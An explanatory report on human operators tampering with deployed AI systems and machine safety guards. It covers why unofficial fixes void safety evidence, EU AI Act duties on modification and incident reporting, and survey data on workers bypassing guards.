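# Tampering with deployed AI systems by the people who run them: rules, reporting and the risks of unofficial fixes

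## What counts as tampering, and why a change can void safety evidence

Tampering with a deployed AI system, one already in use, means altering it or disabling one of its safeguards without the permission its rules require. The people who do this often run the system themselves, and they often mean well. They want to repair a fault, or they need a function that the system blocks. Laws, contracts and workplace procedures in many fields still forbid tampering, and they require whoever finds a fault to report it and take the system out of use.

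A sorting robot in a warehouse might have a camera and a learned detector that stops the arm when a person reaches in. One night the robot keeps stopping when no one is reaching in. The technician on shift sees that strips of loose plastic wrap are drifting past the camera and the detector classifies them as human arms. The technician could end the false stops in two minutes by raising the detector's threshold, the score above which it reports a person. The supervisor says to leave the setting alone, switch the robot off, file a report and wait for the manufacturer, who can come on Thursday.

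The manufacturer is the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name. The warehouse company is the *operator*, the person or organisation that runs the deployed system. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, uses the word "deployer" for a professional operator. If the technician raises the threshold anyway, that is tampering, and it is also an *unofficial fix* because the aim is to repair the robot. The same change would be an *approved change* if whoever is responsible for the robot's safety had reviewed, tested and recorded it. A robot is in *quarantine* when it is kept switched off, with its settings untouched, until someone has examined it.

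Changing a deployed AI system without permission is tampering, whatever the motive and even if the change is a fix that works perfectly. Permission can come from a law, a licence, the provider's manual or the operator's own procedures, so one employee may routinely make a change that another is forbidden to make.

### What people alter, and why

A deployed AI system has many parts besides the model, and a person can alter most of them without any skill in machine learning.

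| Part | What it is | Example of an alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers that determine how a model behaves | Training the model further on the operator's own examples |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any user's message | Deleting the line about referring medical questions to a nurse |
| Thresholds | Cut-off values at which the system acts, warns or stops | Raising the score at which a detector reports a person |
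| Filters | Separate checks on what enters or leaves the model | Switching off a check for personal data |
| Approval settings | Rules about which actions need a human's consent | Letting the system send payments without asking |
| Connected software | Databases, tools and libraries that the system uses | Installing a newer version of a library |
| Hardware | Sensors, processors, motors and switches | Replacing a camera with a cheaper model |

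*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding when an AI system is fit to deploy, uses a similar but longer list that includes the system's memory, its data and the setting in which it runs. Srivastava uses the longer list because a model with good test scores can still be used with a tool that moves money and an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. A change to either one alters what the system can do to people without changing the model.

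People who tamper usually want to repair a fault, unlock a function, remove a safeguard that gets in their way, or change behaviour they dislike. These aims overlap in practice. The technician in the warehouse wants only to repair the robot, but raising the detector's threshold also weakens a safeguard, because the detector will miss some arms it would have caught before. The technician will notice that the false stops have ended, but will not find out about the missed arms until somebody reaches in.

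### The usual sequence

Rules against tampering differ in wording and in detail. Put together, they usually amount to eight steps, each of which protects something different.

1. **Do not alter the system.** The fault stays as it was, so other people can find it, and no second fault joins it.
2. **Stop using it.** This protects the people whom the fault could hurt in the meantime.
3. **Report the fault.** Other operators may run the same version. They learn of the danger only if the provider does.
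4. **Preserve the system and its records.** Logs, settings and the unit itself hold the evidence of what went wrong. A restart or a reinstallation can erase it.
5. **Investigate.** Finding the cause guards against a repair that removes the symptom and leaves the fault.
6. **Make an approved change.** Review by someone who knows the whole design guards against side effects that the finder cannot see. The change also enters the *configuration record*, the log of which version, settings and safeguards a system was running at a given time.
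7. **Retest.** The earlier tests concerned the earlier version, and the new one needs results of its own.
8. **Return the system to use.** A named person decides this, so that a half-repaired unit does not drift back into service because a shift was busy.

The survey *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which covers robots and other AI systems that act physically, gives much the same order for responding to an incident: stabilise the situation and protect people, preserve evidence, identify causes, correct the system, and validate the correction before return to service. "Stabilise" is a better word than "stop" for some machines, because a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or supporting a person may cause harm if it halts on the spot. The safe response may be to put the load down first or to hand control to a human.

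### Why the evidence belongs to one version

*Safety evidence* is the tests, analysis and operating record that support a claim that a particular version of a system is safe in a particular use. Srivastava ties such evidence to the configuration, conditions and period in which it was produced, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* likewise limits each safety claim to one combination of system version, task, environment and authority. These limits apply because a test samples the behaviour of one system, and its result carries over to another only if there is reason to think the two behave alike.

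Suppose that the robot's manufacturer ran 3,000 independent trials in which a person reached into the arm's path, and the arm stopped every time. The manufacturer could then say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, though not that it is zero. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 clean trials would be 0.999^3000, or just under 5%, and any higher rate would make that result even less likely. In general, *n* clean trials give an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Srivastava calculates that it takes 29 clean trials to bound the rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The formula assumes that the trials are independent, resemble real use and all test the same system. Most textbooks leave the last assumption unstated because it seems obvious.

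Now the technician raises the threshold and tells nobody. The calculation from the 3,000 trials is still correct, but only for a robot with the old threshold. The altered robot has no established bound on its failure rate, not even one higher than 0.1%. It might fail in 0.05% of cases or in 2%. New trials could establish a bound, and a short test could catch a very bad change, since 149 trials without a failure would rule out a failure rate of 2% or more at the same confidence. But nobody will know to run those trials because the technician didn't report the change.

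Evidence from years of service has the same weakness. Engineers call an argument from a good service history "proven in use". *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) cites a recommendation for the two most demanding levels of industrial safety software: a million hours of operation, at least two years of experience, and detailed documentation of even minor changes. Without that documentation, nobody could tell which version of the software had run for the million hours.

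### What an altered unit does to the rest of the fleet

When many copies of a system report into one set of figures, altering a few copies can distort the figures for all of them. Suppose each robot in a fleet of 1,000 has 1,000 encounters with a person. The approved version is intact in 950 robots and fails in 0.1% of encounters, which gives 950 failures. Technicians have altered the other 50 robots, which fail in 2% of encounters and add 1,000 failures. The fleet's average failure rate is 0.195%, nearly double the rate without the alterations, and the altered 5% of robots account for slightly more than half of the failures.

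Investigators who believe that all 1,000 robots run the approved version will blame that version. They will probably also doubt the original tests, and may rework software that isn't faulty while the 50 altered robots keep the setting that causes the failures. With a configuration record, they could sort the failures by setting and find one failure per unaltered robot and twenty per altered robot.

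They might notice the difference without a record, if the logs show which robot failed. That works only after a lot of use. After 50 encounters each, more than a third of the altered robots would have had no failure yet, and about 46 intact robots would have had at least one, against about 32 altered ones. The list of robots with a failure would then point mostly at the wrong machines. (Statistical tests can sometimes expose an altered model by its outputs, but they need somebody to suspect it first.)

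Unofficial repairs can also make a fault look rarer than it is. If a fault causes failures in 2% of uses and half of the operators quietly repair it, the provider sees a rate of about 1% and gives the problem less priority than it deserves. Operators who followed the rules then wait longer for an official fix.

Mixed fleets also arise without tampering. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) note in *Update Opacity* that two copies of what appears to be the same system can behave differently at different sites because their data, update schedules or installation differ. Knight Capital, a US trading firm, had this problem with conventional software rather than AI. Its automated order router had a feature that was supposed to stop it sending orders once it had filled a customer's request. According to a case brief by Feldman, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight moved that feature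 within the code and never retested it. The SEC, the US securities regulator, dates the move to 2005 and found that it left a function of the router defective. When Knight later changed the router's code, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and no other technician checked, according to the brief. As a result, on 1 August 2012, prices in more than 140 stocks moved erratically and Knight lost $460 million, according to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*. Knight's staff had permission to make both changes, but they did not retest the code after the first or reliably check which code each server was running after the second.

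### How much evidence survives a change

A change to a system doesn't always void all the earlier safety evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) warns that model updates, retraining, refreshed data and new tools can each invalidate earlier evidence, and recommends comparing each version with the last and keeping the results traceable. A provider can also allow for change in advance. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) gives a worked example for a company called RobotCorp, in which the main safety claim covers one instance of a system and updates to it over three months.

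Srivastava proposes that each piece of evidence list the components it depends on and how critical each one is. The response to a change then depends on that rating and the size of the change. If the component is critical, a tiny patch requires a person to confirm that the evidence still holds, a minor change requires a retest, and a major change makes the evidence invalid. If the component is peripheral, a review is needed only after a major change. Srivastava offers these rules as defaults, has not tested them in practice, and does not specify how to treat many small patches that add up. The process also cannot start until someone logs the change, and people who tamper tend to leave their changes out of the log.

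A few changes may need no new evidence on a particular point. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) proves that, in AI systems that run statistical tests, a change that can only turn a positive finding into a deferral, such as adding a human veto, cannot raise the rate of false positives. Removing such a check could raise it. The proof covers only one kind of error in one setting, however, and a veto that delays urgent decisions could do other harm.

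Most unofficial fixes fall between these extremes. The person who makes one believes that it improves the system. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculated how much confidence such a belief can justify. In one of their examples, an assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails in no more than 0.1% of uses, and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Given those beliefs, the expected failure rate of the new system before any testing could be as high as about 11%. This worst case adds the 1% doubt about the old system to the 10% doubt about the change, and assumes that if either doubt is justified, the new system fails every time. Ten tests without a failure lower the figure to about 0.5%, and a thousand lower it to about 0.1%, where it stays however long the testing continues.

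The 11% is deliberately pessimistic, and nobody expects a new threshold to produce a robot that never stops for anyone. Still, it seems right that confidence in a fix should count for little until someone tests the result, and for a good deal afterwards. The earlier failure also still matters after a repair. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 result on software that fails during a test programme. Once the fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing than to start the count again.

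Discarding old evidence altogether is also wasteful, as *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) argues for self-driving cars. In its example, the season changes but the car stays the same. If the assessor is 90% confident that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as roughly 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software changes to later research, so it is unknown how much old evidence should count after a system is altered.

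### The cost of waiting

Waiting for an approved change can also do harm. Operators usually take the faulty system out of use in the meantime, which ends the harm from the fault but works only if people can manage without the system. If they cannot, they either lose a service they need or keep using a system they know is faulty. Banning all updates would also be unsafe because, as Ferrario and Hatherley point out, an unchanged system gradually stops fitting its surroundings as they change.

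Suppose, for illustration, that a fault causes failures in 2% of uses and that the operator cannot stop using the system. An unofficial fix has a 90% chance of lowering the rate to 0.1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 10%. The expected rate after the fix is 1.09%, so waiting would probably hurt more people than acting. If a failed fix would instead raise the rate to 30%, the expected rate is 3.09% and the operator should wait. The decision is difficult because it depends on both how much harm the fault is doing, which the operator can usually see, and how badly a repair could go, which the provider is better placed to judge.

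The length of the delay matters as much. A provider can ask a chatbot a thousand test questions in minutes, but a thousand trials with a robot arm may take weeks. The case for making operators wait is weakest when the provider could test a repair quickly but doesn't.

An operator who alters a system in an emergency can still limit the damage by writing down the old setting, the new one and the time. The change is still tampering, and no tests cover the altered unit. But with that record, investigators can leave the unit out of the fleet's figures, and the provider can restore the old setting and look for the fault.

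## The EU AI Act: who may alter a high-risk system and who must stop using it

The EU AI Act allows operators to alter AI systems, including *high-risk* ones, which it regulates strictly because of what they do. However, an operator that makes a large enough change becomes the system's provider, with all the legal duties of a provider. Other articles set out when an operator must stop using a system and whom it must inform. In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for the rest.

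Some systems are high-risk because of their purpose. Annex III of the Act lists these purposes in eight areas, which include employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Other systems are high-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, that come under an EU safety law listed in Annex I and need an outside body's assessment. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, works through several examples of what happens when somebody changes such a system. (Industrial machines also have their own EU regulation, which the next section covers.)

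### When an alteration makes the operator the provider

Before a provider puts a high-risk system on the market, it carries out a *conformity assessment*. This is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The definition of substantial modification in Article 3(23) refers back to that assessment. In the wording that the law firm Osborne Clarke reproduces in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change to a system already on the market or in use is substantial if both of these are true:

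- the provider did not foresee or plan the change in the initial conformity assessment;
- the change affects the system's compliance with the requirements, or modifies the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 25*, anyone who makes such a change to a high-risk system that remains high-risk becomes its provider. So does anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, or who gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that specific system, though presumably not of the unaltered copies that other customers run. It must also give the new provider technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system must not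 be turned into a high-risk one.

The new provider has to put the altered system through a new conformity assessment, but doesn't always have to repeat every test. Schnurr cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which lets a modifier keep test results for anything the change doesn't affect. This is similar to the approach in the previous section, where a piece of evidence stays valid unless a component it depends on changes.

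Read literally, the Act's definition of substantial modification covers any effect on compliance, good or bad, so an operator who corrects a serious fault might become a provider. The Blue Guide is more lenient. Under it, software updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. Its test for a substantially modified product requires a different kind of hazard or a higher level of risk, so a repair that only made a product safer would not count as a substantial modification. However, the Blue Guide isn't binding law, and it covers products in general.

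An alteration too small to be substantial can still break the Act. Article 26 requires operators to take measures to ensure that they use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions. If those instructions prohibit changing a setting, an operator that changes it is in breach, even though the change does not make the operator a provider.

The Act is weaker on ensuring that others learn of a change. Schnurr finds no direct duty on a modifier to notify the original provider. The new provider must register its system in an EU database, but the original provider may keep counting the altered copy's failures among its own, which affects fleet figures as described in the previous section.

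### A hiring tool under five changes

In Schnurr's main example, a retailer buys a high-risk system that screens job applications. Its provider has assessed it only for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a defined set of skills. The retailer's HR department then uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the provider never used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Schnurr considers this a likely substantial modification, provided that the initial assessment did not anticipate it, because the purpose, data and functions have all changed. The retailer would therefore become a provider.

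Now suppose that the retailer leaves the software unchanged but uses the tool for every job it advertises, from warehouse manager to accountant. Schnurr treats this as ambiguous because the purpose has grown within a single listed use, recruitment, and nobody has said how much growth is too much. It is fair to argue that this growth is substantial, because the Act defines intended purpose to include the specific context and conditions of use set by the provider, and ranking accountants is a different context from ranking shelf-stackers.

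Routine retraining is harder to classify. The HR department might periodically retrain the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which might slightly shift performance between demographic groups. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. If the provider planned for yearly retraining and set limits on how far performance could move, retraining within those limits should qualify, but a retailer that retrains on its own initiative has no such plan to rely on.

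The department could also leave the model and its data alone and use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This can change whom the tool favours. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply. At the old cut-off the tool shortlists 50 men and 40 women, so women succeed at 80% of the men's rate. At the lower cut-off it shortlists 150 men and 90 women. More women get through, but they now succeed at only 60% of the men's rate. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on what the provider assessed. If it tested the whole range of cut-offs that the settings page permits, it foresaw the change. If it tested only the default, the retailer may have become a provider by changing the cut-off, even though its staff had reason to think they were free to change it because the settings page let them.

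In the last variant, the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. The retailer has altered nothing, and the vendor remains the provider. If the initial assessment did not anticipate the swap, the vendor needs a new assessment.

The answers depend heavily on the initial assessment, which gives the provider some power over them. Schnurr describes that assessment's scope as a strategic choice. A provider that assesses a wide range of settings and updates does more work at the start, but its customers can then adjust the system without becoming providers. A narrow assessment takes the provider less work and leaves more of the burden with its customers.

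Changing one AI system can also cause harm through another that depends on it. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses that score to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it on newer patients, following a plan declared in advance, and its scores become more accurate for elderly people. Taken alone, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the ward system may now perform worse, because its provider validated it with the old scores. The Act's definition of substantial modification applies to one AI system at a time, and Schnurr leaves open who should be responsible for the combination.

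### Changes that stay under the threshold

One objection to any threshold is that operators can choose changes that fall just below it. A retailer that wants its hiring tool to prefer applicants who can work weekends could fine-tune the model on past hiring decisions or add a sentence to the system prompt. The effect on applicants might be much the same, but adding a sentence costs less, takes a minute and looks less like a modification.

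The definition in Article 3(23) covers any change to an AI system, whatever the technique, so it includes changes to prompts. Schnurr says future guidance should consider revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities, along with changes to filters, safety thresholds and human oversight. The practical difficulty is that the operator is usually the first to judge whether its own change affects compliance, and it will save a great deal of money if it decides that the change does not.

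For general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, the rule gives prompts an advantage over fine-tuning. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes a provider of it if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Its duties as a provider then cover only the modification. Suppose a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and an operator fine-tunes it on 10 million. Computing power rises roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the fine-tuning uses about one part in 1.5 million of the original amount. The operator would have to train on 5 trillion tokens to reach a third. A new system prompt involves no training, so it doesn't count toward the threshold.

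The one-third figure is easy to apply, but it measures the amount of training rather than its effect. A small amount of training can change a model's behaviour considerably, as the section on language models explains. The figure also applies only to deciding who counts as the model's provider. An operator that fine-tunes the model inside a high-risk hiring tool can stay far below the one-third figure and still substantially modify the tool.

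A lower threshold would catch more of these changes, but also many people who have hardly changed anything. Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. HR staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. At a university, teachers use a similar assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then mark the students' work themselves. Under a strict reading, both organisations might have given an ordinary system a high-risk purpose and so become providers. Schnurr argues that this would run against the Act's aim of matching duties to risk, and that too broad a reading of substantial modification would discourage operators and providers from improving their systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high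 threshold, were among the companies that gave support or input to the paper's series, although Schnurr takes sole responsibility for the content.

The objection about improvement seems right to me where faults are concerned, because an operator that fears becoming a provider may leave a harmful setting in place. But a high threshold can let through many small changes that add up to a large one. If ten updates each lower a tool's accuracy by half a percentage point, accuracy falls from 95% to 90% without any single update looking important. Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI, consider a periodic check on whether a series of minor updates has become substantial in total. Such a check would work only if somebody had kept a record of the updates, but it would fill a gap that also exists in Srivastava's rules for safety evidence.

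### When the operator must stop

Operators must monitor a high-risk system even if they never alter it. The European Commission's online text of *Article 26* requires them to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, monitor the system as the instructions describe, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months where they control them.

An operator must suspend use of a system if it has reason to consider that using it as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider or distributor, and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator), without undue delay. These duties apply even if the operator has no proof and no one has been injured. In the hiring example, a pattern of unexplained rejections among older applicants could be reason enough.

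Article 26 omits some of the eight steps in the previous section. It has no rule on when a suspended system may return to use or who decides, and it requires the operator to keep the logs but not to keep the rest of the system unchanged. An HR department could therefore suspend the hiring tool, reset it to its default settings and lose the configuration that caused the rejections. The duty to suspend covers risks that arise when the operator follows the instructions, so it may not strictly apply if the danger comes from an alteration the operator made against them, although the alteration itself breaches the instructions.

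The provider has wider powers than the operator to end the problem, and stricter duties. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 20*, a provider that has reason to consider that its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its distributors and, where applicable, the operators. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes with the operator that reported it, and inform the authorities. An operator who finds a fault is therefore supposed to stop using the system and report the fault, leaving the repair to the provider.

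### Reporting an incident without spoiling the evidence

Stricter rules apply once a fault has done serious harm. A *serious incident* is one in which an AI system's malfunction or other incident leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The operator must immediately tell the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider must report to the authorities as soon as it has established that the system caused the harm or probably did. RGPD's copy of *Article 73* gives the latest dates, counted from when the provider or, where applicable, the operator becomes aware of the incident:

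- 15 days in the ordinary case;
- 10 days if somebody has died;
- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or for a widespread infringement, meaning unlawful conduct that harms people across several EU countries.

The provider may send an incomplete report to meet the deadline and complete it later. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But it must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system "in a way which may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". This is the closest the Act comes to quarantine, though Article 73 does not require the provider to wait for permission after giving notice.

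The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (September 2025) explains which alterations count. They include software updates, hardware replacements and configuration changes to components directly involved in the incident. Overwriting training data, disabling monitoring tools and modifying log files also count, because investigators may need the data, tools and logs to reconstruct what happened. Article 20 may require the provider to correct a dangerous system immediately, but even a correction that works may destroy the evidence of what was wrong. A provider can satisfy Articles 20 and 73 by disabling the system, informing the authorities and only then installing the fix. Keeping an exact copy of the faulty version would also help.

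The draft also sets time limits for the vaguer terms. According to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), "immediately" means within 24 hours for an operator that has identified a serious incident, and providers also have 24 hours to respond to requests from authorities. If the provider cannot be reached, Article 26 passes the duties of Article 73 to the operator, with any necessary adjustments. Under the draft, a provider counts as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer.

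Suppose the retailer discovers on 1 March that its tool has been rejecting nearly all applicants from certain ethnic groups. It should tell the vendor by 2 March. If the vendor has not replied by 3 March, the retailer has to make the full report by 16 March at the latest, and it must not investigate in a way that alters the tool before it has informed the authorities. It also takes over the duty to find and correct the cause, which may be nearly impossible without access to the model's weights or training data. Under the draft, responsibility can pass quickly to a company that may be unable to fix the problem, though the authorities at least hear about the incident.

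It is less clear whether incidents caused by tampering must be reported. The draft limits reporting to incidents involving a system's intended use or reasonably foreseeable misuse, and it excludes those due to wrong and unexpected use. An operator's secret alteration could fit either description. Moving a slider on the vendor's settings page seems foreseeable, but rewriting the model's code may not be. If authorities read the exclusion broadly, some accidents caused by unofficial changes would never be officially recorded, and regulators would underestimate how often such changes do harm. It would be safer to report an incident first and determine its cause during the investigation.

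Article 73 also does not cover faults that have not yet hurt anyone. The Act does not require anyone to report incidents that are not serious, so providers learn of near misses mainly through the operator's monitoring and the duty to report risks.

### What applies now

The postponement came through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and of the national bodies and procedures for assessing systems. Duties for Annex III systems, such as the hiring tool, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems on 2 August 2028. The *Article 20* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same dates for the provider's duty to correct or withdraw a system.

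Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the same website's page for *Article 73* gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, so the reporting duty would already have begun. But the duty covers only high-risk systems, and most of the rules for those systems are still more than a year away, so it is unclear how much effect Article 73 can have until then. The section on frontier AI developers covers the separate reporting duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

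Guidance is also late. On its page *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission invited comments on the draft incident guidance until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026. It is unclear whether the Commission has published one. According to Schnurr, the guidelines on substantial modification had still not been published in June. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the draft guidelines the Commission issued in May cover only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on compliance will come later. Operators therefore have no official list of changes that are safe to make.

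Liability rules for damage will apply sooner. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person can claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available on the market or puts it into service, also counts as a manufacturer. It is less clear whether this covers a company that modifies a system only for its own use.

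The directive covers harm such as injury and damage to private property. Discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so the rejected applicants in the hiring example would have to rely on other laws. If an altered system injures somebody, the modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect. Proving this may be manageable for a robot with a new camera and a faulty motor. It is much harder after fine-tuning, which can change weights throughout a model, and harder still if the modifier kept no copy of the earlier version.

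## Industrial machines: why workers bypass safety guards, and the EU's tamper-record rule

Workers bypass the guards on industrial machines mainly to save time, to see what they are doing, or to do a job that the guard makes impossible. Most of the machines in the surveys below contain no AI, but they are useful here because safety researchers have studied this kind of tampering for two decades, far longer than anyone has studied altered AI systems. From January 2027, the EU's new machinery law will require new machines, including robots with learned software, to record changes to their safety software.

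A guard is a physical barrier, such as a fence, a cover or a door, between a person and a moving part. Many guards have an *interlocking device*, a switch or sensor that stops the machine when the guard opens and keeps it from starting until the guard closes. Other protective devices need no barrier. A light curtain, for example, stops the machine when a hand interrupts one of its light beams.

### What the German insurers counted and what they estimated

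Germany's industrial accident insurers knew from investigations that workers were bypassing guards, but they could not tell how often because their accident statistics had no code for it. They had recorded 676,690 non-fatal and 385 fatal machine accidents for 1996 to 2000. Their federation, HVBG (now part of the German Social Accident Insurance, DGUV), therefore backed a study of metalworking companies. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006) combined two surveys.

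In the first, 940 people answered a short questionnaire in 2004. About 65% were inspectors or company safety specialists. According to the full report, which DGUV publishes in German, respondents estimated on average that workers had bypassed about 37% of protective devices. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) splits this into 14% permanently and 23% temporarily. Nobody checked the devices, so the 37% is an average of opinions. Later publications often omit that caveat. For example, *Machine safety* (2012), from KAN, the German commission that represents workplace safety in standards work, presents the figure as something the study had shown.

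For the second survey, inspectors described 202 actual cases that they had found on routine visits or that staff had pointed out. These cases are better evidence of why people bypass guards, but they cannot show how common bypassing is, because every machine in the sample had a bypassed guard. Inspectors probably also missed some software changes, which are harder to see.

The link to accidents is similarly uncertain. The 202 machines had been involved in 27 accidents and 13 near misses, but the researchers caution that bypassing may not have been the only cause. They had no comparison group of similar machines with working guards. The 940 respondents blamed bypassing for about a quarter of workplace accidents, but this is again an opinion.

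DGUV repeated the exercise between 2020 and 2022 with 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, whom it recruited through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, gives a lower total:

| | 2004 survey | 2020–22 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| What respondents estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
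| Bypassed permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Bypassed temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

These totals don't establish a decline, because one survey measured the share of guards bypassed and the other the share of machines. If workers bypass one of a machine's four guards, only 25% of its guards are bypassed, but the whole machine counts as bypassed. In the wood and metal industries, the closest match to the 2004 sample, the newer estimate was 39.6% of machines. Still, 57.3% of respondents believed that bypassing had become less common over the previous ten years.

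EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item from a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, reports that bypassing causes about 10,000 injuries a year, some of them fatal. That number is probably based on expert estimates too, because accident records have no code for bypassing.

### Bad discipline or bad design

Many safety professionals see bypassing as a failure of discipline, and the 202 cases give some support to that view. On average, inspectors rated the danger from the bypass at 4.23 on a scale from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high), while the machines' operators rated it at 2.53. Guards bypassed for one particular task stayed bypassed during normal production in 69% of cases. Nearly 60% of those questioned said their company tolerated bypassing, and 14% said the company expected it. Thirty percent of operators also sometimes concealed a malfunction and cleared it themselves,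 although only 36% had training for that work.

The operators' low ratings are understandable, because personal experience is a poor guide to rare accidents. Suppose reaching past a bypassed guard causes an injury once in 20,000 times, and a worker does it ten times a day for 220 days a year. The worker has about a 90% chance of getting through the first year unhurt, which will feel like proof that the practice is safe. Over 30 years, that chance falls to about 4%. The 2006 report recommends showing workers this kind of projection over a working life.

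Managers' tolerance of bypassing also matters. In the 2020–22 survey, respondents from companies that tolerated bypassing put the share of bypassed machines at 33%, against 22.9% in other companies. They were also about twice as likely to report an accident caused by bypassing (36.8% against 17.9%). Part of the gap in accidents may come from how the survey measured tolerance, which was by whether a superior had known about a bypassed guard. Superiors sometimes find out because of an accident.

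One reason to blame design is that between 30% and 40% of the machines whose guards workers had bypassed for automatic production or for setup offered no safe way to do the job with the guard working. Most of the machines were not old. 58% dated from 1995 or later, and about half had the CE mark, with which a manufacturer declares that a product meets EU rules. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the guard. In *Playing Dangerously with Fire*, an article written with DGUV, Hofmann (2022) attributes most bypassing to flaws in how the machine's protection was designed.

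The newer survey supports the same conclusion. Asked which tasks most often led to bypassing, 63.3% of respondents named finding and clearing faults, 52.1% named setup and adjustment, and 51.1% named repair. In these tasks, a worker has to get close to the moving parts and watch them. Bypassing would be less likely to cluster there if carelessness were the main cause.

Machine design seems to explain more of why workers start bypassing guards, since discipline does not help when a task cannot be done with the guard in place. Design does not explain why so many guards stay bypassed after the task is over. Supervision and training look like the better remedy for that problem.

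### Assessing the incentive to bypass

The 2006 study led to a method for finding incentives to bypass guards before a machine is built, a DGUV assessment matrix called *Incentive to bypass protective devices*. The designer lists each task the machine will need, including cleaning, setup and repair, and each operating mode in which someone might do it. For every combination, the designer asks whether the worker can do the task with the guard in place and what the worker would gain by bypassing it, such as saved time, a better view, more precision, less effort or fewer interruptions. If the gain is large, the designer changes the machine.

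Suppose that a robot lifts jars from a conveyor into boxes, inside a fence with an interlocked door. A jar tips over and jams the conveyor about 20 times a shift. An assessment might look like this, with invented figures:

| Task | With the guard in place | With the guard bypassed | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a tipped jar | 4 minutes, because the robot has to restart its whole sequence | 30 seconds | High |
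| Set the grip for a new jar | Impossible, because the robot moves only with the door shut and nobody outside can see the grip | Possible | Very high |
| Refill the stack of boxes | 1 minute, from outside the fence | 1 minute | None |

Bypassing the door saves 3.5 minutes per jam, or 70 minutes over a shift with 20 jams. A stronger lock would not reduce that incentive. If the designer instead lets the robot resume from where it stopped, clearing a jam properly takes one minute, and bypassing the door saves only 10 minutes a shift. If a guide rail then cuts the number of jams to four, bypassing saves two minutes a shift. Setting the grip needs a separate setup mode, in which the robot moves slowly and only while the worker holds down a switch.

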